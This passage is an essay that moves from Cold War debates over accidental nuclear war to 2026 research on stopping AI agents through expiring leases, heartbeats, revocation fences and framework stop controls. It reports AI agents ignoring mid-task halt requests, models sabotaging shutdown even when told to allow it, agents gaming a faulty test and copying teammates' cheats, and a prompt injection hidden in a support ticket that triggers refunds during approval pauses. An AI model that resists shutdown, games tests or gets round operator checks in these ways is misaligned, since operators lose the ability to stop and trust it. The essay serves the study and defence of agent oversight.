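| American: an Arctic inspection zone | 10 | 1 (Soviet Union) | 0 | Vetoed |
| Soviet: an end to the flights | 1 (Soviet Union) | 9 | 1 (Sweden) | Rejected |

In the UN Security Council's *817th Meeting* (1958), the American delegate, Henry Cabot Lodge, replied that the complaint was an obvious attempt to keep American planes on the ground, where they would be "sitting ducks for a surprise attack". He argued that the Soviet Union could not believe its own case, because it had refused the inspection that would have addressed its complaint. Sobolev answered that the Americans had insisted on a vote they knew would end in a veto, and that their plan did not remove the danger of a sudden war.

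Lodge's point about sitting ducks was good. SAC launched on warning because its bases were vulnerable, and the Soviet draft offered nothing to protect them. His inference from the veto is much weaker, because a government can sincerely fear accidental war and still refuse to admit foreign inspectors, particularly if secrecy is part of its defence. The Soviet argument may also have been correct even if it was dishonest.

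Inspection would have helped with the first move in the sequence, because observers and radars in the Arctic could have shown that a supposed missile was a meteor. It would have helped less with the second, because inspectors could have reported that bombers were flying north, but a precautionary launch would have looked the same as a real attack until the bombers reached the fail-safe point. To tell them apart, Soviet officers would have needed to know where that point was and trust the crews to turn round there.

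The votes are poor evidence about the danger, because most of the nine countries that opposed the Soviet draft were American allies. Sweden, which was neutral, voted for inspection and abstained on the flights.

### Accidents and decisions

Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist who had worked at RAND, thought the phrase "accidental war" left out an important step. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), he wrote that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." An accident could only prompt someone to decide, so preventing accidents was half the remedy. The other half was to make the wrong decision less tempting.

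He asked what choice an enemy leader would face at such a moment. Normally the leader chooses between starting a war and having no war, and the threat of retaliation makes peace look better. After an accident or a false alarm, the leader may fear that war is coming anyway, and so compare a war that he starts with a worse one that the other side starts. A threat strong enough to deter him in the first case may fail in the second.

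Wohlstetter and Rowen had used hypothetical figures to show how much the strength of a retaliatory force could matter. They imagined Soviet leaders who expected ten million dead from American retaliation if they attacked, and perhaps 150 million dead if the United States struck first. A leader who cared only about expected deaths would do better to attack once he thought the chance of an American strike was above about 7 per cent (ten divided by 150). If retaliation would kill 100 million, the threshold would be 67 per cent. No real leader would reason so mechanically or know the numbers so well, but the calculation shows why a weak retaliatory force is dangerous in a crisis, even if it looks sufficient in ordinary times.

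Schelling saw that much of what makes retaliation frightening also makes a first strike frightening. Adding bombers to a vulnerable force increases both threats, and the enemy may become more afraid of waiting. He concluded that the whole danger of accidental war rested on the advantage of striking first. If attacking an hour sooner gained nothing, a leader who saw something odd on the radar could wait for better evidence.

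Positive control did part of what Schelling wanted. It let the president launch the bombers to protect them without deciding on war, so he did not have to make that decision within fifteen minutes. But he still had to make it within a few hours, before the bombers reached the fail-safe point, and a Soviet leader watching them approach had less time to decide than before.

### Surviving an attack or reacting to it

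The Winter Study Group, which examined command and control for the Air Force in 1960, favored forces that could survive an attack over forces that had to react to one quickly. If enough weapons and commanders would survive the first explosions, nobody would have to act on a radar warning. Under positive control, SAC still had to launch its bombers quickly, but it could bring them back. A force that could survive an attack would not need to launch on warning, so the other side would have no launch to misread.

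This argument depends on engineering and money, not on how honest either government is or how well crews obey. The weapons needed shelters or submarines that would survive an attack, and the people who gave the orders had to survive too. Wohlstetter and Rowen warned that many missiles in strong shelters would not be enough without a working chain of command. They also doubted that weapons would be safe merely because they moved, since an enemy could track and destroy a small number of moving launchers.

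The United States also could not simply switch from one kind of force to the other. In 1960 most of SAC's bombers stood in the open, and until something better was ready, they could escape only by taking off. Wohlstetter and Rowen themselves recommended an emergency airborne alert for the B-52s while stronger bases were being built. During those years, positive control was probably the best way to use a force that was already badly placed.

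### Two novels

Schelling thought that novelists had been more explicit than analysts about how a war might begin. He especially admired *Red Alert* (1958), which Peter George wrote under the name Peter Bryant. In the novel, a SAC general believes that war with Russia is inevitable and that the United States will do badly unless it strikes first. He sends his bombers to attack, hoping to force the government to follow.

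The turn-back rule is useless here because the crew receives a go-code from the right headquarters in the right form. The crew can authenticate where the order came from, but not whether the sender had permission to give it. Soviet leaders had raised this possibility in December 1957. The Foreign Broadcast Information Service noted that some of their letters to Western governments that month warned of war through "evil intent" as well as through error.

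Schelling did not think SAC was as badly organised as George's novel suggested. He supposed that George had invented the crucial details, and he valued the book for showing how plausible such a story could be. A single coherent counterexample, even a fictional one, is enough to refute the claim that authenticated orders make unauthorised war impossible, but the novel cannot show that any real SAC general was able to do what the fictional one did. Daniel Ellsberg did find a small version of the same weakness outside SAC, among the pilots at Kunsan.

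In the novel *Fail-Safe* (1962), by Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler, an equipment fault, rather than anyone's malice, sends a go-code to one group of bombers. Jamming keeps headquarters from correcting the mistake in time, and once the crews have passed the fail-safe point, they are trained to ignore spoken orders, even from the president. They destroy Moscow. To convince the Soviet government that the attack was an accident and prevent a wider war, the president has a bomb dropped on New York.

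In the preface to their novel, Burdick and Wheeler wrote that an accident of this sort was bound to happen eventually, because machines and people are fallible. The philosopher Sidney Hook objected in *The Fail-Safe Fallacy* (1963) that an event can be possible without being inevitable. He also argued that the novel had the procedure backwards, since a breakdown under positive control would bring the bombers home.

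Hook's first objection is logically sound. If the risk of accidental war stays at 1 per cent a year, there is about an even chance of one within 70 years, and a war becomes nearly certain if the risk lasts long enough. If the risk starts at 1 per cent but halves every year, the cumulative risk never reaches 2 per cent. So Burdick and Wheeler needed evidence that the risk would not fall, and they had none. Albert Wohlstetter made a similar complaint the same year. Zarate and Sokolski quote him urging scepticism about sweeping predictions "tied to a prescription" for urgent action.

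Hook's second objection is only half right. A breakdown that leaves crews in silence does bring them home, but in the novel a breakdown produces a message, and the rule gives no protection against that. Machines do sometimes fail in this way. In 1980, a faulty chip put false missiles on SAC's displays. A false go-code is much less likely to arise by chance, because it has to match what the crew is carrying. Random digits would match a particular eight-digit order once in 100 million attempts. But a genuine stored order released by a fault would already match, so the risk depended on whether SAC had a machine that could send one without a person, which Hook could not settle by analysing the meaning of "fail-safe".

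The Air Force's film *SAC Command Post*, from 1963–64, was apparently meant to answer novels like *Fail-Safe* and *Red Alert*. It depicted a system in which machines could not launch an attack without human action. If that was accurate, an electrical fault alone could not have started the war in *Fail-Safe*. The film was a weaker answer to *Red Alert*, in which a general in the chain of command orders the attack. It probably changed few readers' minds, because the Air Force seems never to have shown it.

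## How expiring permissions can stop delegated AI agents

Once a bomber crew had accepted a go-code, only another message could stop the crew. A software permission can avoid this weakness by expiring. In the simplest design, an AI agent receives a signed permission that lists what it may do and gives an expiry time a minute or so away. The agent acts through tools, such as a payment service or a code repository, and each tool checks the signature, the list and the time before it carries out a request. Unless someone renews the permission, the tools refuse all the agent's requests after it expires.

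Both parts of this design are old. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) recommended fail-safe defaults, under which a system refuses access unless it finds a permission. A forgotten rule then locks out a legitimate user rather than letting in a stranger. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) added the time limit. Leases were meant to let computers on a network keep local copies of shared files without working from outdated ones. Each lease let a computer rely on its copy for a fixed term, and if that computer crashed, the others only had to wait for the term to end. Ordinary failures could slow the system down but could not make its data wrong, and short leases limited the delay.

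### Leases, heartbeats and revocation

A lease is a permission that ends at a set time unless someone renews it. A heartbeat is a regular signal, and agents must stop if they no longer receive it. One heartbeat can keep a thousand agents working, whereas each agent needs its own lease.

Revocation means cancelling a permission before it expires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists many reasons to revoke a permission, including a leaked password, false information planted in the agent's memory, a change of model, and the end of the task. Revocation on its own is go by default, like recalling a bomber, because a tool that misses the cancellation will keep accepting the permission.

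Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, produced this failure deliberately. They built a network with eight gateways, which are programs that stand between an agent and its tools. Two receivers each passed cancellations on to four of the gateways. Both receivers acknowledged and stored the cancellation, but the researchers had cut the link between one receiver and its gateways. Those four gateways kept accepting the cancelled permission, and 112 of 225 calls took effect. The result was the same in all 30 rounds, and again on a second network built separately.

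The 112 calls show that an operator can receive a truthful acknowledgement while half the system carries on. The researchers had assigned exactly that many calls to the disconnected gateways, so the number does not measure how often revocation fails in practice. In a test with a live agent on ten tasks, when a cancellation reached the gateways, they refused all 31 calls the agent made afterwards. When the cancellation got stuck at the receivers, the gateways allowed 344 calls, which made 145 changes to files and databases. Liu and colleagues would call a revocation complete only when every listed gateway has confirmed it and separate records show no further changes during a set period.

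A tool could instead check with a central service before each action that the permission is still valid. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) recommends this in most cases, but notes that every transaction then waits for a network reply. The tool also needs a rule for when the service is unreachable. Refusing the request is stopping by default, whereas accepting it would let anyone defeat a revocation by breaking the connection.

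A lease limits the harm from a cancellation that never arrives. If the permissions in the gateway experiment had been 60-second leases, and the gateways had checked the time, even disconnected gateways would have stopped accepting the permissions after about a minute.

### How long a stop takes

Suppose an operator decides to stop an agent just after it has renewed its lease. The longest possible delay is:

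delay = lease term + clock error + longest action that cannot be interrupted

A 60-second lease that has just been issued has 60 seconds left to run. If the tool's clock is two seconds behind the clock of the service that issued the lease, the tool accepts requests for two seconds longer. A request accepted at the last moment may start an action that takes ten seconds and cannot stop halfway, such as a transfer between two databases. That action would end 60 + 2 + 10 = 72 seconds after the lease was issued.

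Shortening the lease helps only up to a point. A one-second lease would still leave a delay of 13 seconds, and the agent would have to renew the lease constantly. To reduce the delay further, the operator would need more accurate clocks, or tools that split long actions into steps and check the permission before each one. The 72 seconds also begin only when the operator decides to stop the agent. If the operator takes an hour to notice a problem, a shorter lease barely reduces the total delay.

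### Permissions passed to sub-agents

Agents often divide a task among sub-agents, and this delegation can defeat the time limit. Suppose the operator has stopped renewing the main agent's 60-second lease. Just before it expires, the agent gives a sub-agent a new 60-second lease to finish the work. That sub-agent does the same for another, which does the same for a third. The four leases end after 60, 120, 180 and 240 seconds, so work can continue for four minutes, plus any clock error and the time needed to finish the last action. With more sub-agents, it could continue indefinitely. This can happen without any agent trying to escape control, since each may only be handing over unfinished work.

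The remedy is a rule that no sub-agent's lease may outlast its parent's. If the main agent delegates after 59 seconds, the sub-agent gets one second, so the limit for the whole chain stays at 60 seconds. Yakung (2026) proposes this rule in *Agent Credential Attestation Protocol (ACAP)*, a draft for internet engineers. The draft also gives each sub-agent narrower permissions than its parent and a credential that records how many times agents have passed the task on. South (2025) had warned in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* that such chains lacked clear ways to narrow permissions at each step.

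The rule makes renewals slower because a sub-agent at the bottom of the chain can get more time only after every agent above it has. A long chain therefore needs several successful renewals in a row. An operator can also stop one branch by refusing to renew it, without disturbing the others.

Delegation can also multiply how much an agent may spend. In *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, Zhu and Wang (2026) consider an agent that may spend 100 units of money and then produces two modified successors. If each successor inherits a copy of the permission, together they can spend 200 units, even if both obey the rules and their leases end on time. Under their protocol, successors instead divide what remains of the original allowance. If an operator cancels an ancestor's permission while a descendant is offline, the tools reject the descendant's requests when it reconnects.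 Restoring an old version of an agent does not restore the money it has already spent.

Zhu and Wang tested their program on 32 decisions whose correct outcomes they had fixed beforehand. They ran each decision through two software set-ups, and all 64 results were correct, with 28 requests allowed and 36 refused. A separate checking program rejected all 28 records that they had falsified to test it. These tests are good evidence that the program follows its rules, but Zhu and Wang chose the cases, so the tests provide little evidence about situations they did not think of.

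### Missed renewals

Expiring permissions can also stop a useful agent before it finishes its task. If an agent has a 5 per cent chance of missing each renewal, independently of the others, it has a 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, chance of completing a task that needs 20 renewals. If the agent gets three independent tries at each renewal, the chance of missing all three is 0.05³, or one in 8,000, and it completes the task about 99.75 per cent of the time.

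If the agent waits ten seconds before deciding that a try has failed, the two extra tries add 20 seconds. To renew only as often as before, the operator would have to extend the lease from 60 to 80 seconds, which would raise the longest delay before a stop from 72 to 92 seconds. The agent could instead start renewing earlier within the same 60 seconds, but it would then need more renewals to finish the task.

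The 99.75 per cent figure also assumes that tries fail independently. They may not if agents share one renewal service, much as SAC's bombers shared a few ground stations. Suppose that 1 per cent of renewals fall during an outage that outlasts all three tries, and that independent faults account for the rest of the 5 per cent failure rate. The chance of completing the task then drops to about 82 per cent. More tries would barely raise that chance, but a second renewal service in another place might.

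### Heartbeats for swarms of agents

Four designs from 2026 add different checks to the basic lease.

| Design | What a tool checks before acting | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat-bound credentials | Whether the parent agent has sent a recent signal | Sub-agents go on working after their parent has stopped |
| Root-scoped quiescence | Whether the request depends on a cancelled permission | Queued work outlives the agent that started it |
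| Commit-time authorization | Whether a current approval covers this exact action | An approval changes just before the action |
| Continuous authorization | Whether the request matches the agent's latest authority | Conditions change while the permission is still in force |

*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) describes an operator who shuts down a parent agent while the 50 sub-agents it coordinates are still changing a company's software. The sub-agents may hold OAuth tokens, the usual way to grant limited access between web services, which typically last 15 to 60 minutes. Deochake proposes that the parent agent sign a short message every ten seconds. Each sub-agent must attach a recent message to its requests, and tools reject any message more than 30 seconds old. Because the tools count age in whole ten-second steps, a message can remain usable for almost another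 ten seconds. Sub-agents can therefore keep their access for up to 40 seconds after the parent stops, plus clock error and the time to finish any action already under way.

The tool needs only the parent's public key and its own clock, so it can reject an old heartbeat even if the network fails. But the sub-agents need new heartbeats to keep working, so a broken link will stop them too. The tool cannot distinguish a broken link from a shutdown, just as a bomber crew at the fail-safe point could not tell why it had heard nothing.

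In Deochake's measurements, sub-agents lost access within 39.2 seconds, close to the calculated 40. In a second test, with shorter settings and a 20-second limit, shutting down the top agent in a four-level group of 49 cut off all the others within 16 seconds. A third test used five agents running on GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model. After their parent was shut down, agents with OAuth tokens made 175 tool calls in the 44.7 seconds Deochake watched them. Agents that needed heartbeats made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and then no more.

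The heartbeat stopped the agents sooner without slowing them down, since both groups made about four calls a second. At that rate, the first group could have made about 14,000 calls before its one-hour tokens expired. But even 48 calls after a shutdown could do a lot of damage if any of them can delete a database.

Deochake reports a 90-fold improvement over OAuth by comparing the 40-second limit with a one-hour token. An ordinary 40-second lease would stop agents just as quickly, but the heartbeat has less overhead because one 168-byte message serves all of a parent's sub-agents, so nobody has to issue each of them a new credential.

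Deochake also simulated 100 sub-agents on an unreliable network. When the network lost 10 per cent of heartbeats, tools wrongly refused 0.15 per cent of requests. An agent has to miss four heartbeats in a row to exceed the age limit, which would happen only 0.01 per cent of the time if losses were independent. Most of the extra refusals probably came from agents that missed their first heartbeat and so had nothing to attach. In a different simulation, agents passed heartbeats to one another. When each agent forwarded them to three others, about 11 of the 100 agents never received any, however reliable the links were. When each agent forwarded them to five others, all 100 received them.

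A heartbeat shows that the parent is running, but not that it is behaving well. If the parent malfunctions and nobody notices, it will keep signing heartbeats and its sub-agents will keep working. Anyone who steals its signing key can also produce valid heartbeats until someone tells the tools to stop accepting that key. Deochake recommends keeping the key in protected hardware.

### Work that is already in a queue

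The 72-second calculation assumed that the longest action takes ten seconds. But agents can schedule jobs, leave messages in queues and make reservations with other companies, and these may take effect hours after the agent has stopped.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes how an agent's purchase can go through after the agent has stopped. A service correctly confirms that it has cancelled the task, the operator revokes the agent's credential, and the agent's program shuts down. But a queue has already accepted a message from the agent, and a worker elsewhere uses it to turn a reservation into a purchase.

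Zhu and Wang aim for "root-scoped quiescence", a state in which a cancelled permission can no longer cause new actions by any route. Their protocol has four main steps.

1. A central record cancels the original permission, so nobody can issue new permissions that depend on it.
2. Each tool puts up a fence, which is a rule that refuses any later request depending on the cancelled permission, even if the request had been waiting in a queue.
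3. Each service lists what it accepted before its fence went up. A coordinator also matches messages sent between services with messages received, so that none goes missing in transit.
4. A separate program decides whether the permission is quiescent, not quiescent or indeterminate. Missing evidence makes the answer indeterminate, however long the operator waits.

The protocol also covers workers that serve two people. If one person's permission ends, the worker may continue under the other's only if that permission is sufficient by itself and the system records the switch. Without this rule, the operator would have to either stop legitimate work or let the worker keep using the cancelled permission while nominally working under the other one.

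To find out which step stops an action, Zhu and Wang scheduled one and then tried to stop it in different ways. The action went through in both cases where they relied only on an acknowledged cancellation. It also went through when they cancelled the original permission centrally without a fence. With the fence in place, the tool refused the action in four cases, including two that involved a restart and a program with an outdated copy of the records. All 17 test cases, including these, gave the expected result.

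The comparison is convincing evidence that the logic works, because the scheduled action was the same and only the fence stopped it. But the tests ran on local software with harmless dummy actions. In practice, every outside company the agent uses would have to install a fence and report honestly on its queue. Zhu and Wang prove that if a service offers no way to list or block its remaining work, nobody can reliably certify that the agent's permission has lost all effect. Likewise, a lease cannot stop a queue that never checks it.

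### Checking at the moment of action

An agent may read an approval, spend ten minutes preparing a change, and then make the change after the owner has withdrawn the approval. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines 17 security notices about since-fixed flaws in three agent products. In 12, the product did something the approval had never covered. In the other five, the approval remained in effect after a change that should have ended it. In one of these, a user approved running a script, and the product ran it after someone had rewritten it.

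Santos-Grueiro's answer is commit-time authorization. The tool must find a complete, current approval for the exact action in the same step that makes the change permanent, so the approval cannot disappear between the check and the change.

"Complete" matters because a tool can reach the wrong decision from facts that are all true. Suppose an owner approves a change to version 7 of a document. The document moves to version 8, and the owner approves the change again but then withdraws the second approval. The first approval is still live and the second names the current version, so a tool that checked for each fact separately would find both, although no live approval covers version 8. Santos-Grueiro's system requires both facts to come from the same approval.

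Often one service keeps the approvals and another makes the change. The first then issues a single-use permission for the exact action, with an expiry time. Santos-Grueiro proved that the second service can use the permission no later than its term plus twice the largest error of either clock after it is issued. The error counts twice because one clock may be fast and the other slow. With a 60-second term and clocks accurate to one second, the limit is 62 seconds, which matches the first two parts of the 72-second calculation. Withdrawing the approval does not cancel a permission already issued, so the permission is still a lease, but for a single action.

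The term can be very short if the services are close together. In tests on one cloud machine with 16 programs working on separate items, about 95 per cent of the changes went through with a term of a tenth of a second, and nearly all did with three tenths. When all 16 tried to change the same item, only one succeeded, because its change created a new version and the other 15 had approvals for the old one. Refusing them was correct under the policy, but each would have needed a fresh approval to continue.

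### Authority that can shrink and recover

A lease is either valid or expired, but Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes that an agent's authority should also shrink when the evidence for trusting it gets weaker. For example, a trading agent may be allowed to trade alone because it passed tests in calm markets. If prices then swing violently, those tests are no longer a good reason to trust it, even though the agent and its instructions are the same. The system could lower the agent's trading limit or require a person to approve each order. New evidence could restore the agent's authority, but never beyond a ceiling set by the person it works for.

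Each change to an agent's authority gets a new version number. Suppose the agent queues an order under version 41, and the system cuts the agent's limit before the order goes out. The current version is then 42, so the tool rejects the old order, and the agent has to ask again under the new limit. This can stop an action before a lease expires and before the operator notices a problem.

The method depends on someone recording what each permission relies on. If nobody has written down that the trading tests assumed a calm market, a crash will not reduce the agent's authority. In Shajari's test scenarios with a simulated broker, the system cut and restored authority and rejected outdated orders. The tests covered only trading, where conditions are unusually easy to measure. It would be harder to write down what would make an agent less trustworthy at answering a company's email.

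### An outside check and an instruction

All four designs put the check outside the AI model. An operator could instead instruct the agent to stop when its permission ends. That might work, but it would depend on the model detecting that the permission had ended and then following the instruction.

In one of Deochake's tests, a message told an agent to ignore authentication errors and keep going. When the only protection was a guardrail within the agent's own software, the agent made 20 tool calls after its permission had ended. With the heartbeat check, the agent still obeyed the message and tried ten times, but the tools refused every attempt, much as a coded lock on a bomb would stop a disobedient crew.

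An agent that doesn't know its permission has lapsed can be as serious a problem as one that disobeys. Santos-Grueiro told five models to make changes only while their approval and its conditions still held, then altered the approval or one of its conditions during the task. Without a notice of this, GPT-5.6 Sol still completed the task without authority in 25 of 36 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. With a notice, they did so in one and zero. Two smaller models did worse, with 10 and 15 unauthorised completions despite a notice, although in most of the 15 the model had requested its change before the notice could arrive.

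In a related test with LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, the facts changed while requests were waiting for a person's approval. LangChain carried out all 28 requests without valid authority. Even a perfectly obedient model could not have stopped them, because the model had no turn between the change and the action. In matching runs, a check added at the tool refused all 28.

An outside check can block only the actions that pass through it. South notes that agents that operate a web browser, clicking on pages as a person would, bypass the controls built into the usual connections between programs. An agent that can use a saved password in a browser may therefore keep working after its lease has ended. The agent must also have no access to the service that renews its lease, or it could renew the lease itself.

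Someone also has to decide whether to renew each lease. With 60-second leases, one agent working for eight hours needs 480 renewals. South warns that people who face too many requests will approve them by reflex, so a program would have to handle most renewals. If that program renews every lease automatically, a valid lease shows only that the program is running. The operator could instead have the program check the agent's recent actions before each renewal, and require a person's approval at a few important points, such as before the agent spends money or publishes its work.

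## What experiments and incidents show about stopping AI agents

A tool that checks leases can refuse an agent's requests even if the agent doesn't cooperate. But many tools don't check leases, so to stop an agent that uses them, an operator has to send it a message or press a stop button in the software that runs it. Experiments from 2026 measured how often these methods work, and records of real incidents show who, if anyone, ended the harm.

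### Refusals on arrival and halts in mid-task

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested whether agents obey a written request from the computer they are working on. The request is a line of text in a standard format with a short notice in plain English. A "deny" notice, shown when the agent connects, is a request to leave. A "halt" notice, shown while the agent is working, is a request to issue no more commands and report to its operator. Because the agent's password still works, both notices depend on its cooperation, just as a website's robots.txt file depends on web crawlers choosing to stay out of the parts of the site it lists.

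Munirathinam tested refusals by asking agents to find out how full a server's disk was. In the mid-task test, they had to check the server's disk, memory, load and busiest programs, and the halt arrived after their first or second command.

| Model | Left after a refusal | Stopped after a halt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 20 of 20 | 0 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 of 20 | Not tested on this server |
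| GPT-4o | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 of 3 | Not tested on this server |

Llama registered the refusal in only three of its 20 attempts and mostly produced garbled output, so its result doesn't show that it defied the refusal. Without any notice, the five models completed the disk check in 98 of 100 runs, so the refusals made agents leave.

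A model's behavior in one test did not predict its behavior in the other. GPT-4o-mini always left when it was refused on arrival, but it never stopped when told to halt mid-task. Gemini was the least obedient of the four main models on arrival, but the only one that ever stopped mid-task. An operator who tested only refusals would have picked the wrong model for a job that might need interrupting. The samples are small, but the gap between Gemini and GPT-4o-mini on the same mid-task test is far too large to be due to chance.

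The placement of the halt request affected whether the two OpenAI models noticed it. In 20 runs the request came at the end of a command's output, and no agent mentioned it. In another 20 it came as a message in the conversation, and every agent mentioned it, but none stopped. They ran about two and a half more commands on average, most of the remaining task, and then reported that someone had asked them to halt.

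Munirathinam acknowledges that these agents may have been finishing up rather than defying the request. The remaining work was short and could not damage anything. An agent halfway through deleting a database might behave better or worse. Most of the models were also already old in June 2026. But the notice had asked the agents to run no further commands, and an operator who sends a halt cannot count on the remaining work being harmless.

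Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish ran more than 100,000 trials and found a stronger form of this behaviour. They warned agents that their computer would shut down before the task was finished. Several models sabotaged the shutdown even when explicitly told to allow it, in the worst case 97 per cent of the time.

Munirathinam also tried a stop that didn't need the agent's cooperation. A small program read every tool's output before the agent did and ended the run as soon as it found the halt notice. It stopped all 120 runs with a notice, across six models, and none of the 60 runs without one. When the same models had to stop by themselves on the same task, they did so in 28 of 120 runs. Gemini accounted for 20 of those, and the other five models stopped in only 8 of their 100 runs. The program's perfect score is unsurprising, because a program that ends the run on seeing a fixed line of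 text can hardly fail once the line arrives. The result mainly confirms that the program worked with six different models.

### Stop buttons that leave some actions running

Developers usually build agents with a framework, a software toolkit that passes the model's requests to tools. Frameworks let an operator pause an agent for approval, cancel its run or set a time limit. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) checked these controls in six widely used frameworks: LangGraph, its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI's Agents SDK and CrewAI. The small test programs contained no AI model, because Khan was testing whether the framework itself would hold an action back.

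| Control | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Approval | In all five frameworks that ask before acting, another action in the same step went ahead during the pause |
| Cancellation | In all five Python frameworks, a tool running on a separate thread could finish its action after the run had ended |
| Time limit | In three frameworks, an action took effect after the software had reported a timeout |
| Resuming | Both versions of LangGraph repeated an action that they had already completed |

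CrewAI is missing from the approval test because it requests human feedback only after a tool has run. Some frameworks handled particular cases well. For example, OpenAI's toolkit rejected a time limit on a kind of tool it could not interrupt.

The approval failure occurs when an agent does two things at once. The framework pauses one branch to ask a person for approval but continues the other. If the risky action is on the other branch, it has already happened when the person clicks "reject". Khan generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph to find out when this occurs. All 577 actions scheduled in the same step as the approval ran during the pause, while all 363 actions that came after the approval on its own branch waited. A developer can therefore avoid much of the danger by putting an approval directly before each risky action.

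Khan then ran four AI models in LangGraph on three tasks, with 300 runs per model. A consequential action went ahead during an approval pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs, or 18 per cent: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek.

The 18 per cent figure measures how often models bundled their requests on Khan's chosen tasks, not how often approvals fail in ordinary use. Khan chose tasks that tended to cause the problem and put the approval and the action on parallel branches, so the action went ahead every time a model requested it together with something else. On a separate set of customer-service tasks, models made 71 batches of requests that would have needed approval, and none included a harmless look-up of the kind that set off the failure. But when Khan gave GPT-4o jobs with two independent steps, such as releasing software and notifying colleagues,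 it requested both steps at once in all 500 runs.

An attacker can also cause this bundling. Khan hid an instruction in a customer's support ticket to issue a refund. GPT-4o bundled the refund with look-ups in 95 of 100 runs, Llama in 19, Claude in 7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none. In all 121 cases, the refund went through while the framework was waiting for a person's decision.

Khan's remedy is a separate program, SoundGate, that every action has to pass through before it takes effect. It held back the action in all 215 failing runs and added about a millisecond to each change. Like a tool that checks leases, it can hold back only actions that reach it.

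### Whether agents check who sent a stop

SAC's crews authenticated a go-code before obeying it. None of these experiments tested whether an agent does the same with a message to stop or continue. In the nearest comparison, Munirathinam sometimes told the agent in its instructions that the owner had authorised the disk check, while the server still displayed its refusal. When told this, GPT-4o went ahead in four of five runs, while GPT-4o-mini left in all five. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, left in both of its runs, reasoning that the server's own notice outweighed a second-hand claim of permission.

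The agents in these runs had to choose between two claims, neither of which they could verify. Going ahead may have been the right choice, since a server's owner can allow an agent to use it. To test whether agents authenticate messages, a researcher would have to send the same message from a genuine sender and an impostor, give the agent a way to tell them apart, and see whether the agent used it.

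The program that stopped all 120 runs does not check the sender either. It reacts to a line of text, so anyone who can put that line in a web page or file the agent reads can stop the agent. Daniel Ellsberg heard a similar explanation for why the bombers had no stop code. For most AI agents, a false stop loses only some work, so an operator might reasonably accept stops from almost anyone and demand proof only for messages to continue. That policy would be a poor choice for an agent that keeps a hospital's computers running. Khan likewise leaves the operator to verify that an approval recorded in SoundGate came from someone entitled to give it.

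### Sub-agents that outlive their parent

Cancelling an agent may leave its sub-agents running. This happened in Deochake's experiment when the sub-agents held ordinary web tokens. Khan found signs of the same problem in public bug reports. One user described a LangGraph sub-process that kept running after a cancellation, and others complained that cancelling a run did not reach the deepest active agent.

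Khan counted 13 reports from March 2025 to May 2026 that directly described a failed stop, but only two were about cancellation. These reports confirm that the fault occurs outside the laboratory. They cannot show how often, because nobody knows how many runs people cancelled without trouble or how many leftover sub-agents went unnoticed.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes what the software around a model would have to do to stop an agent completely. No tool may start after the stop, open requests for approval must close, and helper agents must stop and be able to report who stopped them. The document lists these requirements as tested, but one stop test failed once in ten grouped runs, and the developers found no cause. With so few runs, the true failure rate could be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. If it is one in ten, a single run of the test would have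 a 90 per cent chance of passing.

The same document describes a fault in the message sent to the model after a stop. When a stop closed an open request for approval, the model received the message "denied, do not retry", although nobody had denied the request. An agent that resumes work later may therefore avoid an acceptable action.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

The major at Kunsan feared that if one pilot attacked without orders, the rest would follow. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that AI agents copy one another's cheating. The experiments did not test stopping, so they cannot show whether agents would copy a teammate that ignored an order to stop.

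Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Every agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. Vaid told the agents not to use special tricks to pass the test, and to write "ABORT" and explain if they could not complete the task. One way to cheat was to write code that recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass it.

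Seven per cent of agents running GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, cheated when working alone. When those agents worked in teams that shared a record of their work, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. A single accepted cheat raised the rate from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see a cheat.

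Rejecting cheats did not reliably prevent further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. The rejected entries still contained working code that passed the test.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. When networks worked on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the result depended heavily on the task.

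Warnings worked best when they came early. If an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat before the system had accepted the cheat, 20 per cent of agents cheated. If the cheat was already marked as accepted, 82 per cent cheated despite the same warning. An honest agent's abort note in the shared record, placed above its code, made almost no difference, with 78 of 84 agents cheating compared with 81 of 84 without the note. In Munirathinam's runs, agents overlooked a halt in a command's output but noticed it in the conversation. The two studies used different agents and tasks, but both suggest that models easily overlook messages buried among working material.

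If disobedience to a stop spreads the way cheating did, an operator would have to stop a whole team at once, before any agent's continued work appeared in the shared record. A researcher could test this by sending a halt to a team whose record already showed a teammate continuing to work after being told to stop, and comparing its response with that of a team whose record did not.

### Harm that nobody stopped

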